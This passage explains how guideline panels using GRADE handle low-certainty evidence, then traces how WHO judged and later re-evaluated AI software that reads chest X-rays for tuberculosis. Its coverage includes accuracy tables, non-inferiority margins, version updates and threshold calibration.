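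A panel can also recommend using an intervention **only in research**. This suits a promising treatment with appreciable harms or costs, when recommending it would spread it too early and recommending against it might discourage further study. Andrews and colleagues set three conditions: the evidence is insufficient to support use, further research could greatly reduce the uncertainty, and that research would be worth its cost. The panel should specify the questions and outcomes to study, and may also strongly recommend against use outside research.

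Premature recommendations led doctors to give pregnant women the hormone diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriage. It caused cancers and infertility in some of their children. Early approval is also hard to undo when it requires expensive equipment, because hospitals can't recover the money if the equipment proves unhelpful. Continuous electronic monitoring of the baby's heart in low-risk labours is one example.

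**Good practice statements** give advice that it would not be sensible to test. Alexander (2015), in *Clinical practice and public health guidelines*, gives the example of promptly separating people with TB symptoms from other patients. No study has compared doing this with not doing it, but there is good evidence that symptoms help identify people likely to have TB and that isolation reduces its spread. Collecting all of that evidence would waste the panel's time. A panel should issue such advice without a rating, because a formal search for direct studies would lead to a misleading rating of "very low".

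### Low certainty and the five exceptions

GRADE's general rule is that low certainty leads to a conditional recommendation. Guyatt and colleagues keep this rule in *Core GRADE 7* and allow departures only in special circumstances. A strong recommendation implies that people needn't think further, which a panel can seldom justify when it doesn't know what a treatment does.

The working group recognises five exceptions. *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for MAGICapp, software that panels use to write guidelines, lists them with the examples below. It describes them as situations in which a panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong.

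| Situation | Certainty about benefit | Certainty about harm | Strong recommendation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening situation | Low or very low | Any | For | Oseltamivir, an antiviral, for avian influenza |
| Uncertain benefit, certain harm | Low or very low | High or moderate | Against | Azathioprine with prednisone for a disease that scars the lungs |
| Benefits seem equal, one option clearly safer or cheaper | Low or very low | High or moderate | For the safer or cheaper option | Antibiotics instead of radiotherapy for an early stomach lymphoma linked to bacteria |
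| Benefits known to be similar, one option possibly riskier or costlier | High or moderate | Low or very low | Against the possibly riskier or costlier option | Certain newer anticoagulants in pregnancy |
| Possible catastrophic harm | Any | Low or very low | Against | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer |

Most of these exceptions favour caution. Only the life-threatening situation lets a panel strongly recommend a treatment on the basis of an uncertain benefit. Avian influenza, for example, kills many of those who catch it, there was no effective alternative, and studies of seasonal influenza suggested that oseltamivir might help. Patients would have lost little by taking the drug if it turned out to be useless, but some would have died unnecessarily if it worked and doctors had withheld it for lack of better evidence.

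A guideline panel can strongly recommend a drug despite its toxicity. *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) cites a strong recommendation for amphotericin in patients with a life-threatening fungal infection. Doctors are highly certain that it is more toxic than the alternative, but have only low-certainty evidence that it saves more lives. The panel judged that patients facing death would accept the toxicity.

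This exception is easy to abuse. In early 2020 a panel could have made much the same case for hydroxychloroquine. Covid-19 was killing people, no treatment had been shown to work, the drug was cheap, and there were indirect reasons to expect a benefit. Later trials found that it did not save hospital patients' lives. A strong recommendation would have wasted tablets and, more seriously, made it harder to recruit patients for those trials. The exception is safest when a trial is impractical or the treatment is already well understood in a similar disease, as oseltamivir was. When a trial could give an answer within months, "only in research" is usually the better recommendation.

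A possible catastrophic harm can justify recommending against a treatment even if no one has shown that the harm is likely. High-certainty evidence shows that testosterone moderately improves bone density and muscle strength in men who lack it, while only low-certainty evidence suggests that it makes prostate cancer spread. A man with prostate cancer who goes without testosterone loses a modest benefit, but taking it might speed up a disease that could kill him. The Endocrine Society, an American body of hormone specialists, therefore recommended against testosterone for men with prostate cancer.

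The exception for catastrophic harm accepts even "very low" certainty evidence, which by GRADE's own definition gives no reliable indication of the effect. Read literally, that would let a panel recommend strongly against almost any treatment by naming a bad enough harm. *Paradigmatic situations in which a strong recommendation may be warranted* reproduces the 2013 version, which guarded against this by applying only where the benefits were modest. The table on MAGICapp's page lets the size of the benefit vary. The older wording seems better, because a panel should weigh the harm against what patients would give up. With testosterone, one man would bear both the possible harm and the lost benefit, so his own values are a fair basis for the decision. That reasoning would not hold for the release of an AI model.

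Neither exception has a rule for a treatment that might prevent death but might also cause a catastrophe. The exception for life-threatening situations requires only that adverse effects not be "prohibitive", so the panel has to argue each such case individually.

### How often panels break the rule

WHO panels have routinely made strong recommendations on weak evidence. In *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence*, Alexander, Bero and colleagues (2014) examined 456 recommendations in 43 guidelines that used GRADE between 2007 and 2012. Of the 289 strong recommendations, 160 (55%) were based on evidence of low or very low certainty. The share rose to 60% when they added guidelines released by August 2013.

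Alexander's thesis includes a second audit, which sorted the 160 recommendations by whether GRADE would permit them. Only 25 fitted an exception: 10 concerned possible catastrophic harm, 8 a clearly safer or cheaper option, and 7 a life-threatening situation. In another 62 cases, the auditors objected to the rating of the evidence, not to the strength of the advice. They thought 33 of these had evidence that the panel should have rated as moderate or high certainty, and the other 29 were good practice statements that should have had no rating.

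The remaining 73 recommendations, 16% of all those in the audit, are the serious problem because the auditors thought they should have been conditional. One was to massage the uterus of a woman who is bleeding heavily after birth. The evidence that this helps was of very low certainty, and the massage might delay a more effective treatment.

Other guideline bodies do the same. The table adds their figures to the WHO's. Alexander also reports the figures for the Endocrine Society, Yao and colleagues examined two groups of US specialist guidelines, and *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) covers Irish national guidelines. The US heart and cancer bodies use their own grading systems, so their rows are only roughly comparable.

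| Guidelines | Strong recommendations | Based on low or very low certainty | Fitted an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | 289 | 160 (55%) | 25 of 160 |
| Endocrine Society | 206 | 121 (59%) | 35 of 121 |
| US heart guidelines | 715 | 232 (32%) | 26 of 232 |
| US cancer guidelines | 531 | 122 (23%) | 40 of 122 |
| Irish national guidelines | 151 | 96 (64%), including 18 with no studies | At least 55 of 78 assessed |

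Ireland's much higher success rate is partly because half of its guidelines dealt with emergencies, where good trials are scarce and the life-threatening exception often applies. But no Irish panel had cited an exception. Chong and colleagues matched the recommendations to the exceptions afterwards, which is a generous test, since a reader looking for a justification can often find one. *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines* reports that 91 of 104 such recommendations in another set of GRADE guidelines passed. Pass rates range from 11% to 88%, so the exceptions are probably loose enough that auditors, as well as panels, can disagree about them.

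The WHO auditors concluded that readers should be sceptical of these recommendations and that panels needed more training. The auditors had a stake in GRADE, since Guyatt, one of its developers, supervised the work. They also judged panels from the published guidelines, which may omit some of what the panels discussed. But they did present the case for the panels. GRADE may undervalue observational studies, in which case some panels were right about the evidence and used the official rating only because they had to. Panels may also believe that health ministries ignore conditional recommendations.

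That belief has some support. Nasser, Cooke and colleagues (2014), in *Strength of recommendations in WHO guidelines using GRADE was associated with uptake*, compared national guidelines from 20 countries in Africa and Southeast Asia with WHO's advice on HIV and TB, and found that countries were more likely to adopt the strong recommendations. But ministries that read the labels correctly should do this, since a conditional recommendation invites some of them to decline. A panel that calls its advice strong to get it adopted takes that decision away from them, and gives the next ministry less reason to trust the label. Interviews with WHO panellists also revealed less respectable motives. Alexander lists political considerations, attachment to long-standing practices and existing funding, and methodologists who had worked with panels added members' conflicts of interest.

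### What "low certainty" does not mean

A "low certainty" rating means that the studies can't support a confident finding about a treatment. Readers outside medicine often take it to mean that the treatment does not work, which would itself be a confident finding. In the influenza example, the panel rated the evidence on deaths as low certainty, but its best estimate was still that the drug saved lives.

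A prominent case came in early 2023, after Cochrane updated its review of physical measures against respiratory viruses. Trials that encouraged people to wear masks had found about 5% less flu-like or covid-like illness, with an interval from 16% less to 9% more. Many participants had not worn the masks consistently, and the reviewers rated the certainty of their evidence as low to moderate. Commentators announced that the review had shown that masks don't work. Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, publicly called this inaccurate and misleading, and said the results on promoting mask-wearing were inconclusive. The commentators' mistake was partly understandable, because the reviewers had also written that masks in the community "probably" make little or no difference. But the trials had mostly tested the effect of asking people to wear masks, which is a poor guide to the effect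 of wearing one consistently.

GRADE allows a treatment to be recommended even when certainty is low, so it is also a misreading to treat low certainty as sufficient grounds for forbidding one. Low certainty normally leads to a conditional recommendation, and if that recommendation is in favour, most informed people would be expected to accept the treatment. Someone who wants to forbid it has to make a separate argument, for example that it is likely to do net harm or that a catastrophe is plausible enough to outweigh the benefits. A low rating for evidence of harm also doesn't mean that a treatment is safe, because the studies may have been too small or too short to detect the harm.

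## How a WHO panel judged tuberculosis screening software

About 10 million people fell ill with TB in 2019, and 2.9 million of them were either not diagnosed or not reported to WHO, according to its *Rapid communication on systematic screening for tuberculosis* (2020). Many people with TB have no symptoms, so clinics that wait for coughing patients will miss them. WHO's guideline *Systematic screening for tuberculosis disease* (2021) pools 22 studies in which chest X-rays looked abnormal in 94% of people with TB. Questions about symptoms identified only 71%.

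But many countries with a lot of TB have few people trained to read X-rays, and trained readers often disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings. Software could read the X-rays instead. Each program the panel considered returns an abnormality score and a copy of the X-ray with a heatmap or boxes over the suspicious areas. The marked image shows where the abnormality is but doesn't explain the score.

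### Withheld images and hidden brand names

A WHO consultation looked at tuberculosis screening software in 2016 and asked for more evidence. *Diagnostic accuracy of three computer-aided detection systems for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis* (Gelaw, Kik and colleagues, 2023) describes the weaknesses of the studies available. Most covered a single program, some had industry funding, and in others researchers shared their images with the manufacturer or ran them through an online system. Sharing is a problem because a program can do well on images it trained on and badly on new ones. WHO therefore wanted programs tested on a standard library of X-rays from a representative population, with each person's TB diagnosis attached, and considered it essential that developers never get the library.

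By 2020 three groups had evaluated software for screening on these terms. FIND, a Geneva non-profit that works on diagnostic tests, gathered images from earlier studies in several countries. The International Organization for Migration (IOM) used X-rays of migrants bound for the United States. A third group used images from South Africa's national TB survey. All three tested CAD4TB from the Netherlands, Lunit INSIGHT CXR from South Korea and qXR from India, the only such products with a CE mark (a sign that a product meets European rules) by January 2020.

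FIND and IOM ran the programs offline on their own machines, so the images never reached the manufacturers. FIND still keeps its library private so that it can test future versions of the programs on the same images (Kik, Gelaw and colleagues, 2022, *Diagnostic accuracy of chest X-ray interpretation for tuberculosis*). That is a good reason, but without the images outsiders can't rerun the analysis. All three evaluations were unpublished when the panel met, so it had to rely on WHO's separate assessment of their quality.

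The panel had 20 members, including TB programme managers, researchers and representatives of civil society. They worked through the whole screening guideline in 13 online sessions between June and October 2020, according to WHO's *Web Annex A. Methods and expert panels* (2021). WHO hid the software's brand names, so the panel discussed the three products as a class. This made it harder for a member to favour a familiar company. Hiding the names may have worked less well for three members who coauthored FIND's analysis and may have known more about the products than the others.

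### The results the panel saw

Because the user chooses the threshold, a program can have any sensitivity from 0 to 100%. To compare programs, the evaluators set each program's threshold to give 90% sensitivity, WHO's minimum for a TB screening test, and recorded its specificity. They then compared these figures with those of human readers in the same studies.

The panel considered screening separately from triage, which means sorting people who have come to a clinic for care. Triage had its own three evaluations. The table gives the ranges from *Systematic screening for tuberculosis disease*, measured against laboratory tests for TB.

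| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| WHO's target | Above 90% | Above 70% |
| Screening, software | 90–92% | 23–66% |
| Screening, human readers | 82–93% | 14–63% |
| Triage, software | 90–91% | 25–79% |
| Triage, human readers | 89–96% | 36–63% |

The evaluators set the software's sensitivity in this table by choosing the threshold. They chose it by checking the scores against laboratory results, which a new screening programme doesn't have. A programme that followed the manufacturer's advice could do much worse. At 0.55, the threshold its manufacturer recommended for routine screening, qXR caught only 72.2% of the cases in FIND's library.

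The guideline also appears to misstate the human readers' highest sensitivity in screening, giving it as 93%, while WHO's *Web Annex B. GRADE summary of findings tables* (2021) gives 98%. The annex is probably right, because Gelaw and colleagues report that IOM's radiologists caught 98.3% of cases. The same radiologists cleared only 13.7% of the people without TB, which matches the bottom of the specificity range. The highest human sensitivity and the lowest human specificity therefore came from the same people reading the same X-rays, which a table of ranges doesn't show.

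WHO gave ranges because "specific methodological challenges" prevented it from pooling the results. It doesn't list the challenges, but some are fairly clear. The three programs read the same images, so a simple average would count each person three times. The evaluations also covered very different populations, and the threshold needed for 90% sensitivity varied between them. Even without these problems, an average across the three products wouldn't show how accurate any one of them is.

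The panel noted that the software's ranges overlapped heavily with those of human readers and concluded that there was little difference between them. Neither the software nor the readers met WHO's specificity target in screening. The panel recommended the software anyway, because it was comparing the software with the people who would otherwise read the X-rays. This was the right comparison for a health service that has readers. A service without them needs to compare the software with asking about symptoms or doing nothing, and the panel's table doesn't include those comparisons.

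### FIND's evaluation in detail

FIND's evaluation was an individual-participant analysis, which pools each person's records from several studies instead of the studies' published averages. Kik and colleagues used six studies with 2,756 people. Three had screened high-risk groups, including prisoners in South Africa and asylum seekers in the Netherlands, and three had screened the general population in Asia. Only 1,753 people had usable laboratory results, and 528 of them had TB.

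The table gives the pooled results, with 95% intervals in brackets. The second column gives overall accuracy on the same 0.5-to-1 scale as the figures for the Brazilian prison. The last column uses an expert radiologist's opinion, instead of laboratory results, as the reference standard.

| | Overall accuracy | Specificity at 90% sensitivity | Specificity at 94% sensitivity | Specificity at 90% sensitivity, judged against a radiologist |
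|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit | 0.83 | 54.5% (43.0–65.6) | 41.0% (30.1–53.0) | 44.3% |
| qXR | 0.80 | 47.8% (37.5–58.6) | 34.8% (25.3–45.1) | 66.5% |
| CAD4TB | 0.76 | 34.9% (27.9–42.8) | 22.4% (16.9–29.0) | 64.5% |
| Expert radiologists | – | – | 45.6% (31.2–60.7) | – |

The fairest comparison with the radiologists is at 94% sensitivity, the level they achieved. All three programs had lower specificity at that level, though only CAD4TB was clearly worse. CAD4TB also had the lowest overall accuracy against laboratory results in IOM's evaluation. Its manufacturer advised checking the program on each type of X-ray machine, but FIND had too few images to do so, which may have lowered CAD4TB's results. IOM did make such checks, so their absence can't fully explain CAD4TB's weaker performance.

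The ranges make the software look slightly better than this. At a TB prevalence of 0.5%, WHO calculated that the software would wrongly flag between 36 and 93 fewer people per 1,000 than human readers. WHO got this range by subtracting the lowest human figure from the lowest software figure, and the highest from the highest, even though the figures may come from different evaluations. When the programs and the radiologists read the same images in FIND's library, the radiologists performed better.

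The panel had a good reason to discount the radiologists' lead over the software. FIND's two radiologists were experts with more than six years' experience in IOM's screening programme. In many clinics a general practitioner without special training reads the X-rays, so panel members thought the evaluations might underrate the software. Kik and colleagues cite two earlier African studies in which the readers caught only 69.8% and 80.8% of cases.

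Hiding the brand names obscured a difference that a health ministry choosing between products would want to know about. Measured against laboratory results, Lunit's specificity was almost 20 percentage points higher than CAD4TB's at the same sensitivity, and the intervals didn't overlap, but the panel's verdict applied equally to both. A ranking would have been unreliable too, because Lunit came last when a radiologist's opinion was the standard.

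### What the figures mean for 10,000 people

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 1%, or 100, have TB. At 90% sensitivity the software flags 90 of them and misses 10. The number of healthy people it flags depends on specificity. At the bottom of the reported range, 23%, it wrongly flags 77% of the 9,900 people without TB:

0.77 × 9,900 = 7,623

At the top of the range, 66%, the figure is 0.34 × 9,900 = 3,366. The table adds WHO's target for comparison.

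| Specificity | Cases found | Healthy people referred | Total referred | Referrals per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% (lowest reported) | 90 | 7,623 | 7,713 | 86 |
| 66% (highest reported) | 90 | 3,366 | 3,456 | 38 |
| 70% (WHO's target) | 90 | 2,970 | 3,060 | 34 |

At the bottom of the range, the X-ray would be almost pointless, because the programme would send more than three-quarters of the population for a laboratory test and still miss 10 cases, when it could test everyone instead. At the top, the X-ray would avoid nearly two-thirds of the laboratory tests.

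Real screening programmes probably achieve higher specificity than either the software or the human readers did in the evaluations. The 22 studies WHO pooled for X-rays read by humans found a specificity of 89%, whereas human readers in the software evaluations had specificities between 14% and 63%. This is probably because the evaluators could use only people who had given sputum, and most of the studies had asked for sputum only from people with symptoms or a suspicious X-ray. In South Africa's survey, for example, health workers screened 35,191 people but asked only 9,066 for sputum (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024, *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*).

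This selection can make a good reader look bad. A reader with 89% specificity who sees the 9,900 healthy people would clear 8,811 and flag 1,089, and only those flagged would give sputum. If a second, equally good reader then looked at those 1,089 X-rays, most would look suspicious again, and the second reader's specificity would seem very low. IOM's sample was close to this extreme, as more than 90% of its participants without TB had an abnormal X-ray.

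If the software also had a specificity of 89% in an unselected population, it would refer 1,089 healthy people out of 10,000. The Ugandan study described earlier, which screened a whole population with a different program, estimated a specificity of 83.6% at about the same sensitivity, which would mean referring 1,624 healthy people. Selection also inflates the sensitivity estimate, because people with TB but no symptoms and a clear X-ray rarely gave sputum and so weren't counted as missed. The true number of missed cases is probably more than 10.

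### Why the certainty was low

WHO rated the evidence for sensitivity and specificity separately. Both ratings started at high, the usual level for accuracy studies. The raters lowered both by one level for indirectness, because people who had given sputum did not represent everyone a programme would screen. That left sensitivity, based on 1,325 people with TB, at moderate. They lowered specificity, based on 8,391 people without TB, by another level to low for imprecision, because its range was so wide. The overall rating was low, the lower of the two.

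"Imprecision" seems the wrong name for the second problem, because chance was not the main cause. The specificity range was wide because results varied across programs and populations, which GRADE calls inconsistency. Testing thousands more people in the same places would not have narrowed the range. The rating would be low under either name, but the annex's label misleads readers about what research would raise it.

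The triage ratings were also moderate for sensitivity and low for specificity. The raters were concerned about inconsistency too, since two of the three studies lacked data, such as HIV status, that might have explained the differences. They didn't lower the rating for it because they had already lowered it for imprecision. This shows that raters sometimes adjust their reasons to reach an overall rating they find sensible.

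A larger limitation is that the rating covers only the software's accuracy, not whether it improves anyone's health. Panel members scored the importance of outcomes such as death for other questions in the guideline, as GRADE requires, but for questions about tests WHO fixed the outcomes in advance as sensitivity and specificity. If the raters had treated accuracy as a surrogate for health outcomes and lowered the rating again, it would have dropped from low to very low.

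The panel's approach can reasonably be defended because the software replaces a human reader in screening that WHO already recommends for other reasons. If the software and the reader flag the same people, those people get the same sputum tests and treatment, so a trial that counted deaths would add little. But this defence also assumes that screening itself does good, and the evidence on that is mixed. In one trial, communities with annual door-to-door sputum testing had 45% less TB after three years than communities with usual care. Another trial, which encouraged people to bring in sputum samples, found no reduction. WHO rated both results as moderate certainty.

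Even with equal sensitivity, the software and the human reader could also miss different cases. Each could catch 90 out of 100, but it would matter if the 10 that the software missed were more infectious. The panel couldn't rule this out from its table. The later study is reassuring, since a newer program flagged every man with a medium or high bacterial load, but it covered only one Brazilian prison.

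### The recommendation and its limits

The panel concluded that the benefits of such software would probably outweigh the drawbacks, but it wasn't confident of this. It therefore made a conditional recommendation that the software "may be used in place of human readers" for both screening and triage. Apart from accuracy, the panel's main argument was that software would let countries with few radiologists screen many more people, including people who now have no access to X-ray screening. But the programs need digital X-ray equipment, a computer, a licence and usually a stable internet connection, and WHO warned that introducing them carelessly could create new inequities.

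The recommendation applies only to people aged 15 and over and only to TB of the lungs. The X-ray must be a digital image taken from the front or back, because the panel had no evidence on side views and didn't know whether the results held for film. All the evidence concerned laboratory-confirmed TB, so the advice may not extend to cases that doctors diagnose without a positive test. The recommendation covers other brands of software only if an independent evaluation finds they perform no worse than the three the panel reviewed, a condition that became important as new products and versions arrived.

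*Systematic screening for tuberculosis disease* also calls it "essential" to calibrate the threshold for each setting and population, because the same software at the same threshold had performed very differently from place to place. A TB programme is supposed to collect X-rays and laboratory results from its own population, enter the software's scores in an online tool that calculates sensitivity and specificity at every threshold, and then choose a threshold. WHO provides a protocol for this.

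Calibration is the most important of these limits because it addresses the main weakness in the evidence. The panel couldn't say what the software's specificity would be in a given district, but the district could measure it. A service that skips calibration is using a threshold that nobody has shown to work there. Requiring calibration does, however, shift work from the panel to health services, some of which want the software because they are short of skilled staff.

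### Judging a product by its outputs

The panel judged the programs and the radiologists in the same way, by how often their readings agreed with laboratory results. It looked at how many people with TB each found and how many healthy people each flagged. It did not require an explanation of how any of the programs worked, and it did not use the reasons radiologists can give for their readings.

This was a sensible way to handle software that nobody could inspect, and several features of TB screening made it possible. The software had one narrow task, and laboratory tests could usually show whether its answer was correct. The evaluators had images the developers had never seen, so the software couldn't have done well by memorising them. False positives were also easy to correct, because everyone the software flags has a further test before treatment. Missed cases have no such safeguard, so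 the evaluators fixed sensitivity first.

The method depends on its reference standard, and the one for TB misses some cases. In *Computer-Aided Detection Shows Promise for Tuberculosis Screening*, Enesco describes a study by Macpherson and colleagues (2024) that followed people who lived with TB patients. Among those the software flagged but routine sputum tests cleared, over 30% were found to have TB on more thorough testing or developed it later. An accuracy study that stopped at the routine test would have counted all of them as false positives. Some of the "healthy" people in the worked example may therefore be ill.

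Testing outputs also reveals a weakness only if someone looks for it, because overall figures can hide a group for whom the software works badly. Kik and colleagues saw signs of lower accuracy in women, people without symptoms and people who had had TB before, but the groups were too small for a firm conclusion. *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* later found that most of the programs were significantly less accurate in people with past TB, and that the make of X-ray equipment affected some of them. WHO's *Screening* lists HIV status, age, sex and smoking among the characteristics that still need study, along with what patients and health workers think of the software.

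Knowing how the software worked might have suggested which groups to check first, but the checks would still have been needed. A plausible account of how a program reads an X-ray predicts its error rate no better than a plausible mechanism predicts a drug's benefit.

The clearest gap in the panel's evidence was on diseases other than TB. A human reader looking for TB may also notice a tumour or an enlarged heart. WHO listed the software's inability to detect other lung diseases as a drawback. Some manufacturers said their programs could detect them, but the panel had no data to check this. A program could therefore match a radiologist on every figure in the panel's table and still be a worse reader of chest X-rays because it missed other diseases.

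That gap matters more in triage than in screening. Most people in a screening programme feel well and didn't ask for an X-ray. A patient who comes to a clinic with a cough wants to know the cause, which a low TB score doesn't identify. WHO acknowledged that missing another disease has different ethical consequences for people who seek care, but the panel gave both uses the same conditional recommendation.

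## Keeping a recommendation valid when the software changes

The 2020 WHO panel reviewed three programs, and the manufacturers of all three have since released new versions. Competitors have also entered the market, and Qin and colleagues counted 16 products by 2024. The accuracy figures behind the recommendation therefore described software that health services were using less and less.

Drugs rarely cause this problem, because a tablet made this year contains the same compound as those in the original trial. TB screening software is a neural network, a program that learns to recognise patterns from examples, and retraining it can change the score it gives every X-ray. In GRADE's terms, a study of version 6 is only indirect evidence about version 7. A panel could lower its certainty or meet again with each release, but WHO chose to keep the recommendation unchanged and test the products.

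### Recommending a class

The 2021 recommendation applies to a class of software and names no product. WHO repeated the wording in a 2025 guideline on TB in people with other illnesses, and the recommendation is still conditional.

Under this arrangement, a panel decides once whether a class of software does more good than harm, which requires judgements about values, cost and equity. Evaluators then decide, as often as necessary, whether a particular product performs well enough to belong to that class. Once someone has set the standard, this second decision is mostly measurement.

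WHO has moved the same way with laboratory tests for TB. For years it endorsed individual products, but it now concentrates on classes of technology. In 2024 and early 2025, it created two classes of simple molecular tests and placed in them several products it had already endorsed one by one.

The idea suits laboratory tests better than software. Molecular tests in one class all detect the genetic material of the TB bacterium in broadly similar ways, which gives some reason to expect a new test to behave like the others. Two X-ray programs may have only their task in common. Different companies trained them on different images, and nobody can inspect the programs to see whether they rely on the same features. Membership of the class is therefore weak evidence that a program works, and most of the assurance has to come from the test for admission.

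### What "no worse" means

The usual test for admission is a non-inferiority test, which starts from a margin, the largest acceptable shortfall. The new product passes only if the 95% interval for the difference excludes any shortfall as large as the margin. An ordinary comparison tests whether two products differ, and a small study can miss a real difference.

Suppose an old and a new program read X-rays from the same 760 people with TB. Both catch 634 of them, the old program alone catches another 50, and the new program alone catches another 20. Sensitivity is then 684 out of 760 for the old program, or 90%, and 654 out of 760 for the new one, or 86%. The difference is −3.9 percentage points. Because both programs read the same X-rays, its standard error depends mainly on the 70 people about whom they disagree:

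√(70 − 30²/760) ÷ 760 ≈ 0.011

The interval runs from about −6.1 to −1.8 points. With a margin of 10 points, the new program passes, although it is clearly worse than the old one. In a screening programme with 100 cases, it would miss about 14, compared with 10 for the old program.

A study a tenth of the size, with 76 people and the same proportions, would widen the interval to between −10.7 and +2.8 points. An ordinary comparison would show no significant difference, and a manufacturer might advertise that result, but the program would fail the non-inferiority test because it could be more than 10 points worse. The test's main advantage is that it puts the burden of proof on the new program.

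The margin is a value judgement, like the thresholds in a GRADE rating. In a draft specification for manufacturers, WHO (2024) records the panel's suggestion that new software be "not inferior to the products reviewed" in 2020, within a margin of 10% to 20%. That range is wide, and the wording leaves unclear which of the three products is the comparator. The choice matters a good deal. The table shows this by applying both margins, treated as percentage points, to the specificities FIND measured for the 2020 panel.

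| Comparator | Specificity at 90% sensitivity | Lowest acceptable, 10-point margin | Lowest acceptable, 20-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit | 54.5% | 44.5% | 34.5% |
| qXR | 47.8% | 37.8% | 27.8% |
| CAD4TB | 34.9% | 24.9% | 14.9% |

Under the most lenient combination in the table, a program could send 85% of healthy people for a laboratory test and still count as no worse than its predecessors. Under the strictest, it would have to outperform, or nearly outperform, two of the three comparators.

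Keeping the 2020 products as the comparator stops small losses in sensitivity from accumulating. If each generation of software had only to come within 5 percentage points of the last, sensitivity could slip from 90% to 85%, then to 80%, without any product failing the comparison. But a fixed comparator also becomes outdated, and by now a program that merely matched the 2020 software might be a poor buy.

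### The 2025 assessment

WHO put the approach into practice in 2024 by openly inviting manufacturers to submit their software. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a reprint of WHO's announcement by a European HIV patients' organisation, describes the process. FIND first tested the programs on its validation platform. WHO's technical advisory group on TB diagnostics met in January 2025 to consider the results, and WHO published its decisions that June. Six products met WHO's performance standards for screening people aged 15 and over, but WHO still did not recommend the software for anyone younger.

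*Bridging the analog divide* (Codlin, Dao and colleagues, 2026) lists the six. Three are brands the 2020 panel had reviewed. The three new ones are DrAid from Viet Nam, Genki from India and InferRead DR Chest, whose maker is based in Germany, according to the paper.

FIND's platform is central to this process. It holds X-rays, mostly from low- and middle-income countries, linked to laboratory results, clinical information and expert readings, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026), a review of the field. Because the images stay private, a new version can be tested on the same X-rays as the previous one, so any difference in the results comes from the software. FIND's report, an annex to WHO's *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025), treats community screening separately from screening in health facilities,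 which is sensible because the two populations differ so much.

The advisory group had a narrower job than the 2020 panel. It was deciding which products met a standard, so it could use FIND's measurements and keep the panel's judgement about the wider balance of benefits and harms. This makes the process quicker to repeat, but more dependent on trusting one evaluator. The group's members included someone from FIND. That is a milder conflict of interest than having someone from a manufacturer, because FIND doesn't sell the software, but the group would be better placed to criticise FIND's evaluation if none of its members worked there.

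The process also took four years, from the guideline to the list of six, which is longer than most frontier AI models stay in use. During that time, a health ministry that wanted a newer version had to rely on whatever independent studies researchers had published.

### What WHO asks of manufacturers

The next step is prequalification, WHO's procedure for checking the safety, quality and performance of individual products. According to WHO's *Prequalification of Medical Devices*, a pilot for TB screening software began in 2026, and only products that have passed WHO's policy assessment can apply.

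The 2024 draft specification shows what such a check might involve. The manufacturer must test the software on images it did not use for training, from at least two of WHO's world regions. It must compare the software with laboratory results and with a panel of at least three radiologists, and report accuracy at the threshold it recommends to customers. The threshold requirement addresses a weakness in the 2020 evidence, where evaluators picked the threshold after seeing the answers. WHO also asks manufacturers to consider at least one field study with the people who will use the software.

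WHO asks manufacturers for a table of every software version that appears in the evidence, stating for each version what changed, why, and which tests the manufacturer ran. If some of the evidence comes from an earlier version, the manufacturer must explain why the changes don't undermine it. WHO also points manufacturers to draft American guidance on "predetermined change control plans", in which a company describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. WHO removes products from its list if they stop complying.

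These are good rules, but a justification is weaker than a new measurement. The manufacturer knows most about what it changed and has the most to gain from concluding that the change was harmless. Retesting on a private library takes little work once the library exists, because the program only has to read the images again. It would be reasonable to require retesting for any update that can alter scores and to accept a written justification for the rest.

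WHO's draft is less careful about the size of studies. It recommends minimum study sizes for three designs. A case-control study selects people already known to have TB or not, while a cross-sectional study tests everyone who meets its entry criteria. The calculations assume a 10-point margin, human readers who are 90% accurate, and a 90% chance that an acceptable program will pass. The draft calculates sizes for a true shortfall of either 1 or 5 points between the software and the readers, and describes 5 points as more realistic, since thresholds drift in ordinary use.

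| Design | Recommended minimum | Needed if the shortfall is 1 point | Needed if the shortfall is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-control | 760 people with TB | 257 | 758 |
| Cross-sectional screening, 2% with TB | 15,350 people | 15,350 | 41,900 |
| Cross-sectional triage, 10% with TB | 3,100 people | 3,070 | 8,280 |

The recommended case-control study is big enough under the realistic assumption, but the two cross-sectional studies are big enough only under the optimistic one. A program that truly falls 5 points short has 5 points of room before it reaches the margin, instead of the 9 it would have under the optimistic assumption, so the study needs nearly three times as many people to show that the program stays within the margin. The mistake errs towards caution, because an undersized non-inferiority study tends to fail acceptable software and rarely passes bad software. But it would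 penalise the prospective studies that WHO says it prefers.

### New versions and old thresholds

Updates can improve a program considerably. In one South African comparison, CAD4TB's specificity at 90% sensitivity rose from 54% in version 6 to 65% in version 7. If 100 of 10,000 people screened have TB, version 6 would flag 4,554 people without TB and version 7 would flag 3,465, avoiding 1,089 laboratory tests without missing any more cases.

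The service gets that saving only if it also changes its threshold, because the two versions reached 90% sensitivity at different scores. A clinic that installs the update but keeps the old threshold will get a different combination of missed cases and false alarms, and it won't know which. Its service could get worse even though the program is better. Staff would see no sign of this on the screen, because the program would still return a number on the same scale.

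A change in the input images can make a program less accurate even when the software stays the same. Codlin and colleagues tested a single version of Genki on X-rays from 1,466 adults screened in Ho Chi Minh City, first on the digital files and then on mobile phone photographs of the same images printed on film, which many clinics still use. People without TB tended to score higher on the photographs. To reach the same sensitivity of 91.4%, the program needed a threshold of 0.20 with the files and 0.23 with the photographs, and its specificity fell from 89.3% with the files to 81.1% with the photographs. WHO's recommendation covers only digital images, and this result illustrates why a change of input deserves a fresh check as much as a change of version does.

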